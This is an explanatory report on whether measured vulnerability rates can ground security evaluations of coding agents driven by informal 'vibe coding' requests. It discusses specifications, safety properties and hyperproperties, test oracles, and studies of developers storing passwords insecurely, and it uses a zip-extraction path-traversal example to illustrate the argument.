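# Can measured vulnerability rates ground a security evaluation of coding agents that work from informal requests?

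## What does it mean to evaluate the security of code written from an informal request?

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read a codebase, edit files, and run and test code to complete a task. Since early 2025, more and more people have directed such agents with a few sentences of ordinary language, and many never read the resulting code. Security researchers have responded with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks, to measure how often an agent's code is vulnerable. These measurements are hard to apply to code written from a short request, because a vulnerability is a breach of some requirement, and the request may not include it.

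### Coding agents and vibe coding

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes the architecture that most of these systems share. A session starts with a goal in plain language. The host program, the software around the model, adds the conversation so far, any standing instruction files in the project, and only the source files that look relevant, because a large codebase is more than the model can read at once. The model makes a plan and issues tool calls, which the host carries out, such as editing a file, running a command, installing a package or querying a database. The host then builds the program, runs the tests and sends any error messages back to the model, which revises its work and tries again. An agent with enough permissions will also submit the finished change to a shared repository or put the application online.

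This loop corrects whatever produces an error message. A security hole usually produces none.

Code completion, the older form of AI help, has much less autonomy than a coding agent. It suggests the next line or lines, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion before it enters the file. Jha and colleagues rank systems in six levels of autonomy according to what the human still approves. At the level they call "autonomous agent", the human approves only the finished outcome. The levels describe how a product is used, so the same product can be at a low level for a cautious programmer and at a high level for one who leaves it running unattended.

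The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for the unattended end of this range. His post, which Willison (2025) reproduces in full in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, describes accepting every change unread, pasting error messages back without comment, and letting the code grow beyond his understanding. Karpathy thought this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". Willison, a programmer who writes about these tools, defines vibe coding as building software with a language model without reviewing the code. He insists that code a developer has reviewed, tested and can explain is ordinary software development, even if a model wrote it. Some writers now apply the term to any programming in natural language. The narrower sense (informal requests to an agent, with little or no review of the code) is the one that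 matters for security, because the agent's choices can reach the program's users unchecked.

Some experts also skip part of the review. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) admitted to no longer reading every line an agent writes, even for production software. Willison compared this to relying on a service built by another team, but was uneasy because an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose.

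### Requests and specifications

Suppose someone asks an agent, "Let users upload a zip archive of their documents and show the files in their folder." This is an informal request, a natural-language description of wanted functionality that does not include security requirements. A specification describes required and forbidden behaviour precisely enough to decide whether a program meets it. The agent can tell from the request that the files should appear in the folder, but not how large an archive may be, whether a new file may replace an old one of the same name, who else may open the folder, or what should happen to a malicious archive.

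The agent has to settle these questions, because the finished program will behave in some way in each case. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) points out that an agent that delivers a whole web application also picks its defaults for logging in, remembering who has logged in, checking input and choosing third-party packages. Often no human reads the code that implements these choices. Requesters may also have views on security that they leave out of the request. In the coding sessions behind *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), no participant put a security requirement in the first prompt, although participants could state security concerns when asked.

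### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and tests

Two security catalogues have names that are easy to confuse. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of flaw, such as CWE-22, which covers programs that fail to keep a file path inside the directory where it belongs. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives an identifier to each publicly disclosed vulnerability in a particular product. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw, resulting from a weakness, that an attacker can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component.

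The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) add a second condition to the definition of a vulnerability, that it allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A security policy is the set of rules for who may do, read or change what in a given application. According to MITRE, the policy is "generally implicit" and reflected in the code or in the programmer's assumptions. Inferring the policy from these sources works reasonably well when a human wrote the code and can explain its purpose, but it works badly for vibe coding. The requester may have no assumptions about file paths at all, and if an evaluator infers the policy from the agent's code, the code can hardly violate it.

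Evaluators test whether the code works and whether it is secure. A functional test runs the program and checks that it does what the request asked for. A security test typically runs an attack and checks that the attack fails. A security oracle is whatever determines whether code counts as secure. It may be an attack test, a human reviewer, another language model, or a static analyser, which searches source code for suspicious patterns without running it.

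Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, mention a document importer that handles ordinary archives correctly and still lets a crafted one write outside its directory. In Python, such an importer could look like this:

```python
import os, zipfile

def import_archive(archive_path, folder):
    with zipfile.ZipFile(archive_path) as archive:
        for name in archive.namelist():
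            if name.endswith("/"):
                continue
            target = os.path.join(folder, name)
            os.makedirs(os.path.dirname(target), exist_ok=True)
            with open(target, "wb") as out:
                out.write(archive.read(name))
```

A functional test might upload an archive with `notes.txt` and `images/logo.png` and check that both files arrive intact, which they do. But whoever makes a zip archive can give its entries any names, and in a file path two dots mean "the directory above". An entry named `../../app/settings.py` makes the function write to a location outside the user's folder and overwrite the application's own settings. A security test would upload an archive with an entry like that and check that nothing outside the folder has changed. The repair takes a few lines of code that work out the full path before writing the file and refuse any path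 outside the folder. Ordinary archives behave the same before and after the repair, so functional tests that use them give the same results for both versions.

An agent's own tests can miss security flaws for the same reason. Wu and colleagues traced one attempt in which the model Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a service that imports archives of files in YAML (a text format for structured data). The agent read eleven files for context, wrote a 207-line class, compiled the project and wrote its own test with 27 checks. It found and fixed a bug with corrupt archives and extended the test to 33 checks. Its code passed all 14 of the benchmark's hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because it used the YAML library's default loader, which creates whatever program objects the uploaded text names. Two other models used the library's safe loader and passed all the tests.

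### From a benchmark score to a claim about users

A typical benchmark result has the form "agent A produced vulnerable code on X% of benchmark tasks". Readers tend to infer that agent A is this insecure for people who give it informal requests. That inference requires three premises.

1. The standard of security that the benchmark applies to the code also applies to the request.
2. The oracle detects breaches of that standard, and does not report breaches where there are none.
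3. The benchmark's tasks resemble what people really ask agents to do, and the way they ask it.

Each of these can fail while the other two hold.

The standard for judging whether code is secure often comes from a software project's history. For *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected features that open-source developers had once implemented with a vulnerability and later repaired. They removed each feature from the code, had a language model write a request for it that deliberately omitted security, and tested whether the agent's new version had the vulnerability that the developers had repaired. The repair reflects what those developers wanted for their project, but a person who asks for the same feature in a few sentences may or may not be asking for the same protection. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) distinguishes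 two failures that can both produce a low score. The model may have been unable to implement a protection, or it may not have guessed that anybody required one.

Oracles produce both false passes and false failures. Farinha reran two existing benchmarks and found two tasks in which the code never ran during testing, yet the language model judge passed every security test by reading the source. False failures occurred in functional tests. One test registers a user with the password `pass1`, so an application that requires at least eight characters counts as broken and loses credit in any score that requires code to be both functional and secure.

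Zhao and colleagues write that their set-up simulates realistic vibe coding, in which users know what feature they want but not how to avoid the risks. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, reject that claim for every benchmark that has agents add code to an established codebase. In such a codebase, humans have already settled the architecture and decided which parts of the system trust which, whereas a vibe coder's agent makes those decisions itself. Benchmark tasks can also be worded too formally. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, the smallest tasks come with a statement of about 250 lines that sets out interfaces, inputs, outputs and errors. The statement contains no security guidance, but it is not an informal request. A benchmark built from past vulnerabilities also consists of tasks that somebody has already got wrong, so it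 doesn't measure how often agents fail on requests in general.

### Is there anything to check?

People disagree most deeply about the premise concerning the standard, since on one view the oracle has no standard to apply. Zeller (2003), in *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, discusses debugging, but the argument also applies to security. Programmers can formally decide whether something in a program is an error only if a formal specification defines what is correct. Without one, "there are no errors, only surprises", and the programmers must decide whether they like the surprise. Suppose somebody asks for a page that lists the team's expenses, and the agent builds a page that every employee can open. That would be a leak at one company but normal practice at another. A test that fails the page applies the tester's policy, which the requester never saw.

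Farinha makes the milder claim that "the generator was not given the requirements" describes part of the gap that benchmarks report better than "the model writes insecure code" does. Farinha proposes giving agents the requirements and measuring how well they meet them. Farinha has a stake in this proposal, having written the requirements manual that the study tests, but the logical point holds without the manual.

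On the opposing view, any request for software implies some security requirements. Zhao and colleagues expect the agent to "infer implicit security needs". *SecureVibe* (2026), which presents a training method for coding agents, also says a secure agent must be able to plan and test for "implicit security requirements". The editorial board of CVE, a catalogue of vulnerabilities, reached a similar view in August 1999. Unable to find a definition of "vulnerability" that the whole community would accept, it voted to separate "universal vulnerabilities", which are problems under all reasonable security policies, from "exposures", which violate only some. A flaw that lets an attacker run commands as another user is universal. Running the old network service finger is an exposure, because it works as advertised and only helps an attacker gather information. By this reasoning, the archive importer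 is insecure whatever its owner's policy, and the owner's failure to mention security doesn't excuse the flaw.

Both positions go too far as claims about all of security. Taken strictly, Zeller's argument rules out functional errors as well as security errors, because an informal request is not a formal specification of functionality either. Yet anyone would call an importer broken if it deleted the files it received. The board's 1999 list of universal vulnerabilities includes access to data "contrary to the specified access restrictions for that data", which presupposes that somebody has specified the restrictions.

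It therefore helps to split the requirements into two kinds. A default requirement, such as not letting an uploaded archive write outside its folder, holds under any reasonable policy for the request. An application-specific requirement depends on a choice the owner has to make, such as who may see the expenses. Wu and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between defences that "a good agent includes unasked", such as a bounds check, and policies that "the code cannot see".

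Some cases are hard to place on either side of that line. One task that Zhao and colleagues describe is a password check in Django, a widely used Python framework for websites. The agent's version worked, but it returned immediately when an account had no usable password. The site therefore responded faster for such an account than for a username that didn't exist, and an attacker who timed the responses could work out which usernames were real. That would reveal who the patients are on a clinic's website, but it would reveal nothing new on a forum that publishes its member list. Django is used for both kinds of site, so it makes sense for the framework to remove the timing difference, but an agent given a one-line request for a login page may have no way to tell which kind it is building.

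## When can a security property be checked?

The timing leak in Django's password check is hard to judge for two reasons. The evidence is a difference between two response times, so one response does not reveal it. After measuring both times, an evaluator still has to know whether usernames are secret on that site. Computer scientists have a precise theory of how much of a program's behaviour an observer must see to establish a breach. Deciding what counts as a breach is a separate question, part of what the software testing literature calls the oracle problem.

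### Specifications as sets of executions

The theory treats a specification as a property, which is a set of allowed executions. A program has the property if every execution it can produce is in the set. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models an execution as an infinite sequence of program states, each reached from the previous one in a single step. If a program stops, its last state repeats forever.

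A safety property rules out some "bad thing". Formally, *P* is a safety property if every execution outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*. With σ for an execution, σᵢ for its first *i* steps and β for an infinite continuation:

σ ∉ *P* ⇒ there is an *i* such that, for all β, σᵢβ ∉ *P*

A liveness property *P* requires that some "good thing" eventually happens. Formally, every finite beginning α of an execution has a continuation β with αβ ∈ *P*, so no finite beginning rules out satisfying the property.

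"Importing an archive never changes a file outside the user's folder" is a safety property. Once the importer has overwritten `settings.py`, nothing it does later can undo the breach, so a test can stop there. "Every uploaded document eventually appears in the list" is a liveness property. A tester who waits an hour without seeing a document has not refuted it, because the document might appear in the next minute. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

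*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) re-proves the theorem, with computer-checked proofs, in a setting closer to testing, where an observer sees only the beginning of a run. Its logic has three possible answers for a partial run: true if every continuation satisfies the property, false if none does, and otherwise no answer yet. For the importer, the crafted archive produces "false" within a second, but ordinary archives never produce "true" because the next one may be the crafted one.

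### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program step by step and stopping it before a forbidden step. Firewalls and the access checks in operating systems work like this. Such a monitor knows neither the program's future nor what the program would have done with other inputs. It follows that an enforceable policy must meet three conditions:

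1. The policy judges each execution by itself.
2. If it rejects a finite beginning, it rejects every continuation of that beginning.
3. It rejects a bad execution after finitely many steps.

Any policy that meets all three is a safety property. Access control qualifies, since the bad thing is an operation by someone without the right to perform it. Availability does not qualify if it means that nobody waits forever, because any wait could still end. But if the owner sets a maximum waiting time, availability becomes a safety property, and the bad thing is a wait that exceeds the maximum.

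A monitor cannot enforce a time limit in seconds, because time keeps passing after it stops the program. A tester can still record the breach with a stopwatch, so tests can detect some policy breaches that no monitor can prevent.

Schneider also warns about turning informal rules into formal ones. A monitor for "send no messages after reading a file" works only if its designer has found every way the program can send a message, including obscure ones. Similarly, people on a document-sharing site might read a file through a preview, a search result or a notification email that quotes the first paragraph.

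### Why secrecy takes two runs

Noninterference, a standard definition of secrecy, requires that privileged users' actions and secret data have no effect on what ordinary users can see. *Hyperfuzzing* (Blackwell, Becker and Clark, 2023) gives the example of a function that takes a public number and a secret one, and returns 1 if the secret is greater than 2 and 0 otherwise. If a tester sets the secret to 3 and sees a 1, that run alone does not show a leak, because a harmless function that always returns 1 would give the same result. To show the leak, the tester has to run the function again with the same public number and a secret of 1, and see it return 0.

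No single run can refute noninterference, so it is not a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) therefore defines a hyperproperty as a set of sets of executions, which amounts to a list of acceptable programs rather than acceptable executions. A hyperproperty is *k*-safety if *k* finite runs are always enough to expose a breach. Ordinary safety is 1-safety, and noninterference for a deterministic program is 2-safety. Any *k*-safety requirement reduces to an ordinary safety property of *k* copies of the program running side by side. For the function above, the tester writes a wrapper that calls it twice with different secrets and reports an error if the answers differ.

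Some policies cannot be refuted by any finite collection of runs. Certain secrecy policies for nondeterministic programs, for example, require that whatever an outsider observes be compatible with many possible secrets. If one of those possibilities is missing from the runs collected so far, a further run could still supply it. A limit on the average response time over all runs cannot be refuted either, because enough fast responses in further runs could bring the average under the limit.

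A programmer can also break a secrecy policy by filling in details that a specification leaves open. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing arbitrarily. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the policy that they must not depend on it. A version that always outputs the secret bit breaks the policy, even though the original system could behave the same way. By contrast, narrowing a program's behaviour can never break a safety property. An agent that turns a loose request into a program settles many details that the request leaves open.

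Blackwell and colleagues showed that testing in pairs is practical. Their tool, LeakFuzzer, generates inputs and looks for pairs that differ only in the secret part but give different public outputs. They tried it on ten C and C++ programs with known leaks, including Heartbleed, the bug that exposed the memory of servers using the OpenSSL library. Over twenty 24-hour runs per program, LeakFuzzer found all ten leaks, though not in every run. A conventional input generator with either of two add-on error detectors found three. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) describes how a monitor can create the second run itself by running a copy of the program with default values in place of the secrets, then comparing the public outputs.

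LeakFuzzer needs a policy that labels each piece of data as secret or public, though it can work without a description of what a leak looks like. On the Django site, somebody has to decide whether the usernames are secret or public.

### The oracle problem

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a partial function from sequences of inputs and observed responses to true or false, which means it gives no answer for some sequences. They group oracles by where the answer comes from. A specified oracle uses a formal specification, and a derived oracle uses some other artefact, such as an earlier version of the program or its documentation. An implicit oracle uses knowledge that applies to nearly all programs, for instance that a crash is a fault. Where none of these is available, a human decides, using norms and informal expectations.

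A new application built from an informal request has no formal specification and no earlier version. Implicit oracles still work, but the usual ones miss many security flaws. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) compared twelve adaptive and hybrid testing systems and found that only two had security-specific oracles. The others relied on signals such as crashes and failed compilation, which a bypassed login or a business logic flaw does not produce. Barr and colleagues note that implicit oracles are not universal, since even a crash can be desired behaviour in a system built to find crashes.

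Language models now often take the human's place. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which a model writes the oracle or acts as one. Just over half reach a verdict without a specification. Mughal and Bilal propose asking what one would cite to defend the verdict of any such oracle. "LLM as a judge" does not answer this question, because it describes how the verdict is produced but not what it is based on. If a model gives the expenses page from the earlier example a failing verdict, the model's training may be the only thing one could cite.

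Barr and colleagues also assume that there is a "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, although testers rarely know it. That assumption can fail for an informal request. For example, the question of who may see the expenses has no right answer until the owner picks one.

### A working definition

The following definition is original to this report. Let *r* be a request, and let *P(r)* be the set of security policies consistent with *r*, meaning those a reasonable owner could hold while asking for *r*. Assume that *P(r)* is not empty.

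- Code that violates every policy in *P(r)* is insecure.
- Code that satisfies every policy in *P(r)* is secure.
- Otherwise the request gives no verdict.

The restriction to reasonable owners is essential because the words "let users upload a zip archive" do not rule out a policy that lets strangers overwrite the application's settings. If *P(r)* contained a policy that permits everything, no code could be insecure.

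The split between default and application-specific requirements follows from the definition. Clarkson and Schneider treat a policy as the set of programs it allows. In these terms, a policy includes a requirement if every program it allows meets that requirement. A default requirement is one that every policy in *P(r)* includes. Code that breaks it violates all of these policies, so the evaluator can call the code insecure without knowing which policy the owner holds. An application-specific requirement is one that only some policies in *P(r)* include. Code that breaks it may still satisfy another policy in *P(r)*, so the evaluator can't tell from this breach alone whether the code is insecure.

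Conversely, code that violates every policy in *P(r)* always breaks at least one default requirement, namely "satisfy some policy in *P(r)*", though that requirement can be an awkward compound. Suppose some reasonable owners want deleted documents erased at once and all the others want them kept for seven years. Code that erases them after a month violates every owner's policy, although neither rule is a default requirement by itself.

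"No verdict" resembles the missing answer in the logic that Amjad and colleagues study, except that their observer may get an answer by watching the program for longer. An evaluator who lacks a policy has to ask the owner for it, because no amount of watching the program will reveal the policy.

Showing that a program is secure is much harder than showing that it is insecure. Tests can show that a program violates a safety property, but not that it satisfies the property for every input. Reasonable policies can also conflict. If one owner needs links in a contract to work permanently and another wants every link to expire, no program can satisfy both. An agent can't solve this by restricting everything, because a stricter policy also forbids legitimate use. Schneider gives the limiting case, a policy that allows no executions at all.

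### One request, eight requirements

The table applies the definition to eight requirements that a security reviewer might raise about the request "let members upload a zip of documents and share them with their team".

| Requirement | Status under this request | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Archive entries cannot write outside the member's folder | Settled | One run with a crafted archive |
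| A member's text never runs as a database command (SQL injection) | Settled | One run with a crafted file name |
| The site stores no readable passwords (password hashing) | Settled; the strength of the hash needs a threshold | One look at the database after a sign-up |
| The server does not fetch internal addresses that an upload names | Settled | One run with a document that points to an internal address |
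| Uploads have a size limit | Needs only a threshold | One run above the threshold |
| Only the right people can read a shared file | Open, except that strangers may not | One run, once the owner has named the readers |
| Share links expire | Open | One run after the chosen date |
| Error messages do not reveal secrets | Open, except for credentials | Often two runs that differ only in the secret |

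SQL injection occurs when code pastes a user's text into a database command, so a crafted file name can end that command and start another. Reasonable owners disagree about who may read or change which documents, but injection can let an attacker override whatever rules an owner has chosen, so it violates all of their policies.

The password requirement follows from the word "members", which implies accounts. Hashing means storing the output of a one-way function instead of the password, so that someone who steals the database cannot directly read the passwords. If the agent leaves logins to an outside provider, the site stores no passwords and meets the requirement trivially. Good password hashes are deliberately slow to hinder guessing, and checking whether a hash is slow enough requires a threshold.

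The request does not require the server to fetch web addresses. But the agent might add a document preview that makes the server load linked images, and a member could then link to an address that only the organisation's own machines can reach. Under this request, fetching that address would be a breach. If the owner had asked for imports from the company intranet, *P(r)* would be a different set, and which internal addresses the server may fetch would be an open question.

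Published standards for file uploads require a limit but leave its value to the owner. The UK Department for Education's *Handling files* standard calls for a "suitable" file size limit and for checks on the size and number of files in a compressed archive. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, includes a maximum uncompressed size and a maximum number of files in its *File upload* requirements. A particular limit, such as two gigabytes, is a safety property, and one run can refute it. No test can refute the claim that there is some limit, because a site that accepts ten gigabytes might refuse eleven. An evaluator without a number can read the code to see whether it contains any check, or test with something that no reasonable owner would accept, such as a small archive that expands until it fills the disk.

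The phrase "with their team" partly specifies who may read a file. If a stranger can open a team's documents by changing a number in the page's address, the code violates every policy consistent with that phrase. It leaves open whether guests count as part of the team, whether people who leave keep access, and whether a member may pass a file on. Access control is a safety property, so the evaluator could check any of these rules if the owner had chosen one. Getting owners to choose is part of security requirements engineering, and anyone translating the request into a formal specification would face the same gaps.

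The request does not mention links, but an agent might add them as a convenient way to share. The owner may not want links at all, or could reasonably want them never to expire, so setting link expiry involves more than picking a number.

An error message that prints the database password violates any reasonable security policy. Other cases are harder to judge. Suppose a site tells an outsider "you may not open this file" if the file exists and "no such file" if it doesn't. The outsider can then find out which files exist. That hardly matters for `minutes.pdf`, but it could matter a great deal for `redundancies-2027.pdf`. The tester needs to compare two runs, one with the file and one without it, and ask the owner whether the file's existence is secret.

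If an agent answered this request with the flawed importer from the earlier example, one crafted archive would show that its code is insecure, however the code handled guests and links. If the agent fixed the importer and met the other default requirements, there would probably be no verdict.

### Does context settle the open cases?

The main objection to the definition is that *P(r)* depends on far more than the words of the request. A hospital and a chess club could type the same sentence. The law may determine who can read the hospital's files, and professional norms require any developer to hash passwords. An existing codebase may already define roles such as "guest" and "administrator". According to the objection, only one policy remains once an evaluator considers all this, and the evaluator is right to fail an agent that missed it.

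The objection is correct that words alone do not determine *P(r)*. The word "members" implies accounts, but only professional norms make hashing a default requirement. *P(r, c)* is more accurate, where the context *c* consists of facts about the owner, the applicable law and the norms of the profession. Each new fact normally removes policies from the set. If policies are only removed and at least one remains, a verdict of "secure" or "insecure" stands, and only "no verdict" can change. But if an evaluator has excluded a policy as unreasonable and then learns that the site is a training ground for hackers, with deliberate flaws, that policy must be restored.

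It is less clear that context leaves only one policy. The CVE Program's rules are good evidence, because people following them infer policies from context in real cases. Under the version in force since August 2026, people deciding whether an insecure default setting is a vulnerability should consider documentation, general knowledge and common use cases, and should count default settings with surprising or poorly documented security behaviour as vulnerabilities. People can therefore reach verdicts from context, but the rules acknowledge that these decisions can be complicated and may draw more disputes than others, and they allow extra guidance for different industries, legal regimes and cultures. Under the rules, if a product's supplier considers something a vulnerability, others should agree. In vibe coding, the supplier is the person who typed the request, and they may have no view on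 whether something is a vulnerability.

Professional standards often require a choice but leave it to the owner. OWASP's *V5*, the file-handling chapter of its current verification standard, treats a written description of the files an application expects as a precondition for building and verifying the checks. OWASP's *File Upload Cheat Sheet* ranks places to store uploads by security, but tells developers to choose according to "security and business requirements". Norms like these settle some open requirements and turn others into thresholds, but the owner still has to decide whether a guest may read the team's files.

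The evaluator can also have context that the agent lacks. If a hospital's rules forbid guests to read patient files, code that lets them do so is insecure for that hospital. But an agent that received only the one-sentence request could not have known this unless it asked. To score the agent as well as the code, an evaluator has to either give the agent the relevant context or count only what would be a breach in every context the request allows.

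## What happens when human developers are not told the security requirements?

A coding agent given a one-sentence request about sharing documents is in much the same position as a contractor given the same request. Clients were leaving security out of their requests long before coding agents existed. Security researchers have developed methods for working out what clients leave unstated, and have run experiments on what programmers deliver when nobody mentions security.

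### Asking what must not happen

Developers often collect requirements as use cases, which describe how someone uses a system to do something, such as "a member uploads a zip archive". Use cases tend to leave security out. Sindre and Opdahl, in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, explain that clients seldom state security requirements directly. Clients worry about what should not happen, whereas a use case describes what should happen.

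*Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis* (McDermott and Fox, 1999) adapted the technique to harmful behaviour. An abuse case is a complete interaction between a system and one or more actors that harms the system, one of the actors or someone else with a stake in the system. The harm must actually occur, so an intruder who sees a secret encryption key has not completed an abuse case until they cause harm with it, for example by posting it on a public website. The analyst lists the malicious actors with their skills, resources and objectives, works out what each could do, and asks users and customers whether any serious abuse is missing.

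On the document-sharing site, a former team member might still have a working login and use it to download the team's contracts. An owner who reads this abuse case will probably say whether people who leave should keep their access, which the original request did not specify.

Sindre and Opdahl's misuse cases similarly let clients state security requirements without knowing any security technology. In their example of an online shop, a crook obtains the operator's password. They treat the customer's wish that this should not happen as the requirement, and leave the designers to decide how to prevent it.

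The client still needs some idea of what to protect. *An Anti-Pattern for Misuse Cases* (Dashti and Radomirović, 2018) points out that an analyst needs security objectives, explicit or implicit, before anything can count as misuse. Its example is a political party's website that refuses to register the same email address twice. Anyone can type in a public figure's address and learn from the error message whether that person has an account. This is the same kind of leak as the one in Django's password check, on a site where it clearly matters. The site could email its answer to that address instead of showing it on the screen, but an attacker could then use the form to send unwanted mail to strangers, so the site would also have to limit how many messages it sends to each address.

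### What the argument for security takes for granted

*Security Requirements Engineering* (Haley, Laney and colleagues, 2008) defines a security requirement as a constraint on one of the system's functions. For example, a personnel database has the function of providing personnel information, and the constraint is to provide it only to the human resources department. The constraint depends on the setting as well as the software. A spreadsheet program has no need for confidentiality until an executive enters confidential figures.

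Haley and colleagues then ask for a satisfaction argument, which shows that the system as designed can meet the requirement. It has a formal part, a proof from premises about how the components behave, and an informal part, which gives reasons to believe the premises. In the personnel example, the first attempt at a proof fails because the original design returns the data for any request and has no way to identify the requester. The designers could put a guard at the door, add a login, or assume that only HR staff will use the program, an option Haley and colleagues call "dubious at best".

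The proof works with a login, but it includes the premise that anyone with valid credentials belongs to HR. That premise rests on trust assumptions, which are statements about the world that the argument accepts without further support. The analyst also lists what could make the argument fail, such as a dishonest HR employee. One answer is to log every use of HR credentials and email the HR director when somebody uses them from outside the department.

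The flawed archive importer also depends on the trust assumption that whoever makes an archive gives its entries harmless names. A developer writing a satisfaction argument would have to state that assumption, and the owner or a colleague could then reject it. Vibe coding usually involves no such argument, and the assumption stays in code that nobody reads.

### Ready-made lists of requirements

Developers can take some security requirements from published standards. The CERT coding standards, from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, contain rules for languages such as C and Java, including one for extracting zip files safely in Java. OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard lists requirements that a tester can check in a web application. Both consist largely of default requirements, which a developer can adopt without consulting the owner.

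Dashti and Radomirović advise analysts not to spend time rediscovering what such lists contain. Command injection, for example, threatens almost any function of almost any application, so an analyst who writes it down as a misuse case learns nothing about the particular system. They want analysts to concentrate on how people could misuse that system's functions, though they don't dismiss the common attacks. *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models* (van Lamsweerde, 2004) offers a method for "application-specific security requirements", in which the analyst starts from the system's goals and looks for obstacles that an attacker could deliberately create.

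As with upload limits, the lists leave these application-specific choices to the owner. A standard can require the server to check every request for a document against the access rules, but the owner has to supply the rules. A list also helps only if the developer consults it or already knows what is on it.

### The password-storage experiments

Password storage is a good test of whether developers meet a default requirement without being asked, since no reasonable owner wants readable passwords in the database. The computer scientist Alena Naiakshina and her colleagues gave versions of a password-storage task to students, freelancers and company developers.

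*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017) reports a study in which 20 computer science students spent up to eight hours completing the registration function of a social network for a university. The researchers explicitly told half of them to store passwords securely. They gave the others a description that did not mention security and told them that the study was about the usability of programming interfaces. In each half, some students used Spring, a web framework with built-in support for secure password storage, and others used JSF, which required them to implement it themselves. A follow-up study added 20 more students.

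None of the 20 students who weren't told to store passwords securely did so, compared with 12 of the 20 who were told. But 15 of the 28 students with insecure solutions said they would have done better for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* by posing as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They hired 43 freelancers under regular contracts, offering either €100 or €200, to finish the registration page of a site for sharing sports photos. They excluded one freelancer, who suspected a study, from the statistics. In *Replication*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with freelancers who knew it was a study.

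| Participants | Setting | Secure without the instruction | Secure with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Laboratory | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Freelancers | Apparently a real job | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Freelancers | Openly a study | 5 of 21 | 15 of 22 |

The figures for the apparently real job cover the freelancers' first submissions. The instruction multiplied the odds of a secure first submission by about 6.5, though the sample was so small that the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 37.

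The last group was 36 company developers. *Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) reports that they submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students, but that the instruction made a significant difference for them too.

Any use of a hash function counted as "secure" here, which is a generous standard. Of the 13 instructed freelancers who passed, five had used MD5, an outdated hash function, without a salt, and scored one point out of seven on the researchers' quality scale. A salt is a value added to each password before hashing so that attackers can't use precomputed tables. Of the eight instructed freelancers who failed, three stored the passwords in plain text, two used encryption that anyone with the key can reverse, and three used Base64, which rewrites data as ordinary characters and can be reversed without a key.

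Farinha's distinction between a model that can't implement a protection and one that omits it because the request doesn't mention it also applies to these freelancers. Without the instruction, 17 of 21 failed, and with it, 8 of 21 still did. The missing instruction therefore seems to explain roughly half of the failures, and a lack of skill or care the rest.

Asking developers to think before they write code does not replace telling them the security requirement. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), developers who had to write a specification first stored passwords only slightly more securely than those who did not. Across the study, 38% of developers hashed the passwords and 14% salted them. Reviewers can also miss the problem. *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) describes an experiment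 in which 44 freelancers reviewed code that stored passwords insecurely. Their security awareness and the effect of an explicit prompt were similar to those in the programming studies.

### Where developers find their code

All 12 students who stored passwords securely had copied the relevant code, so the quality of their sources mattered. Acar and colleagues tested the effect of sources directly in *You Get Where You're Looking For* (2016). Developers had to store data, set up encrypted web connections, pass messages between components and handle permissions. According to a summary by Naiakshina and colleagues, those who used the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow wrote less secure code.

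That result may be out of date, because people keep editing Stack Overflow's answers and adding new ones. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (2025) repeated six earlier studies of the site with newer data, and four gave significantly different results.

Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable experiment on language models in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*. They asked for Java programs that perform security functions such as encryption and certificate checking, with or without reference material in the prompt. When GPT-5.5, with reasoning set to "none", had only the task description, 36.6% of its valid programs (those that compiled and used the interface the task required) misused a security interface. Adding passages that a semantic search picked from documentation, guides and code examples lowered this figure by 22 to 31 percentage points, depending on the search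 model.

GPT-5.5 produced no detected misuse in 1,016 valid programs when given a list of known mistakes to avoid. But Lu and colleagues took that list from the earlier study that also supplied their criteria for misuse, so the model received something close to the grading criteria. The tasks also specified security functions by name, so the experiment shows how well the models carry out a known security task, but not whether they would address security unasked.

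### Early studies of programmers with AI assistants

*Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) summarises two controlled studies that predate coding agents and compared programmers with and without an AI assistant. Perry and colleagues found that people with an assistant were more likely to write insecure code and were more confident in its security. Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference.

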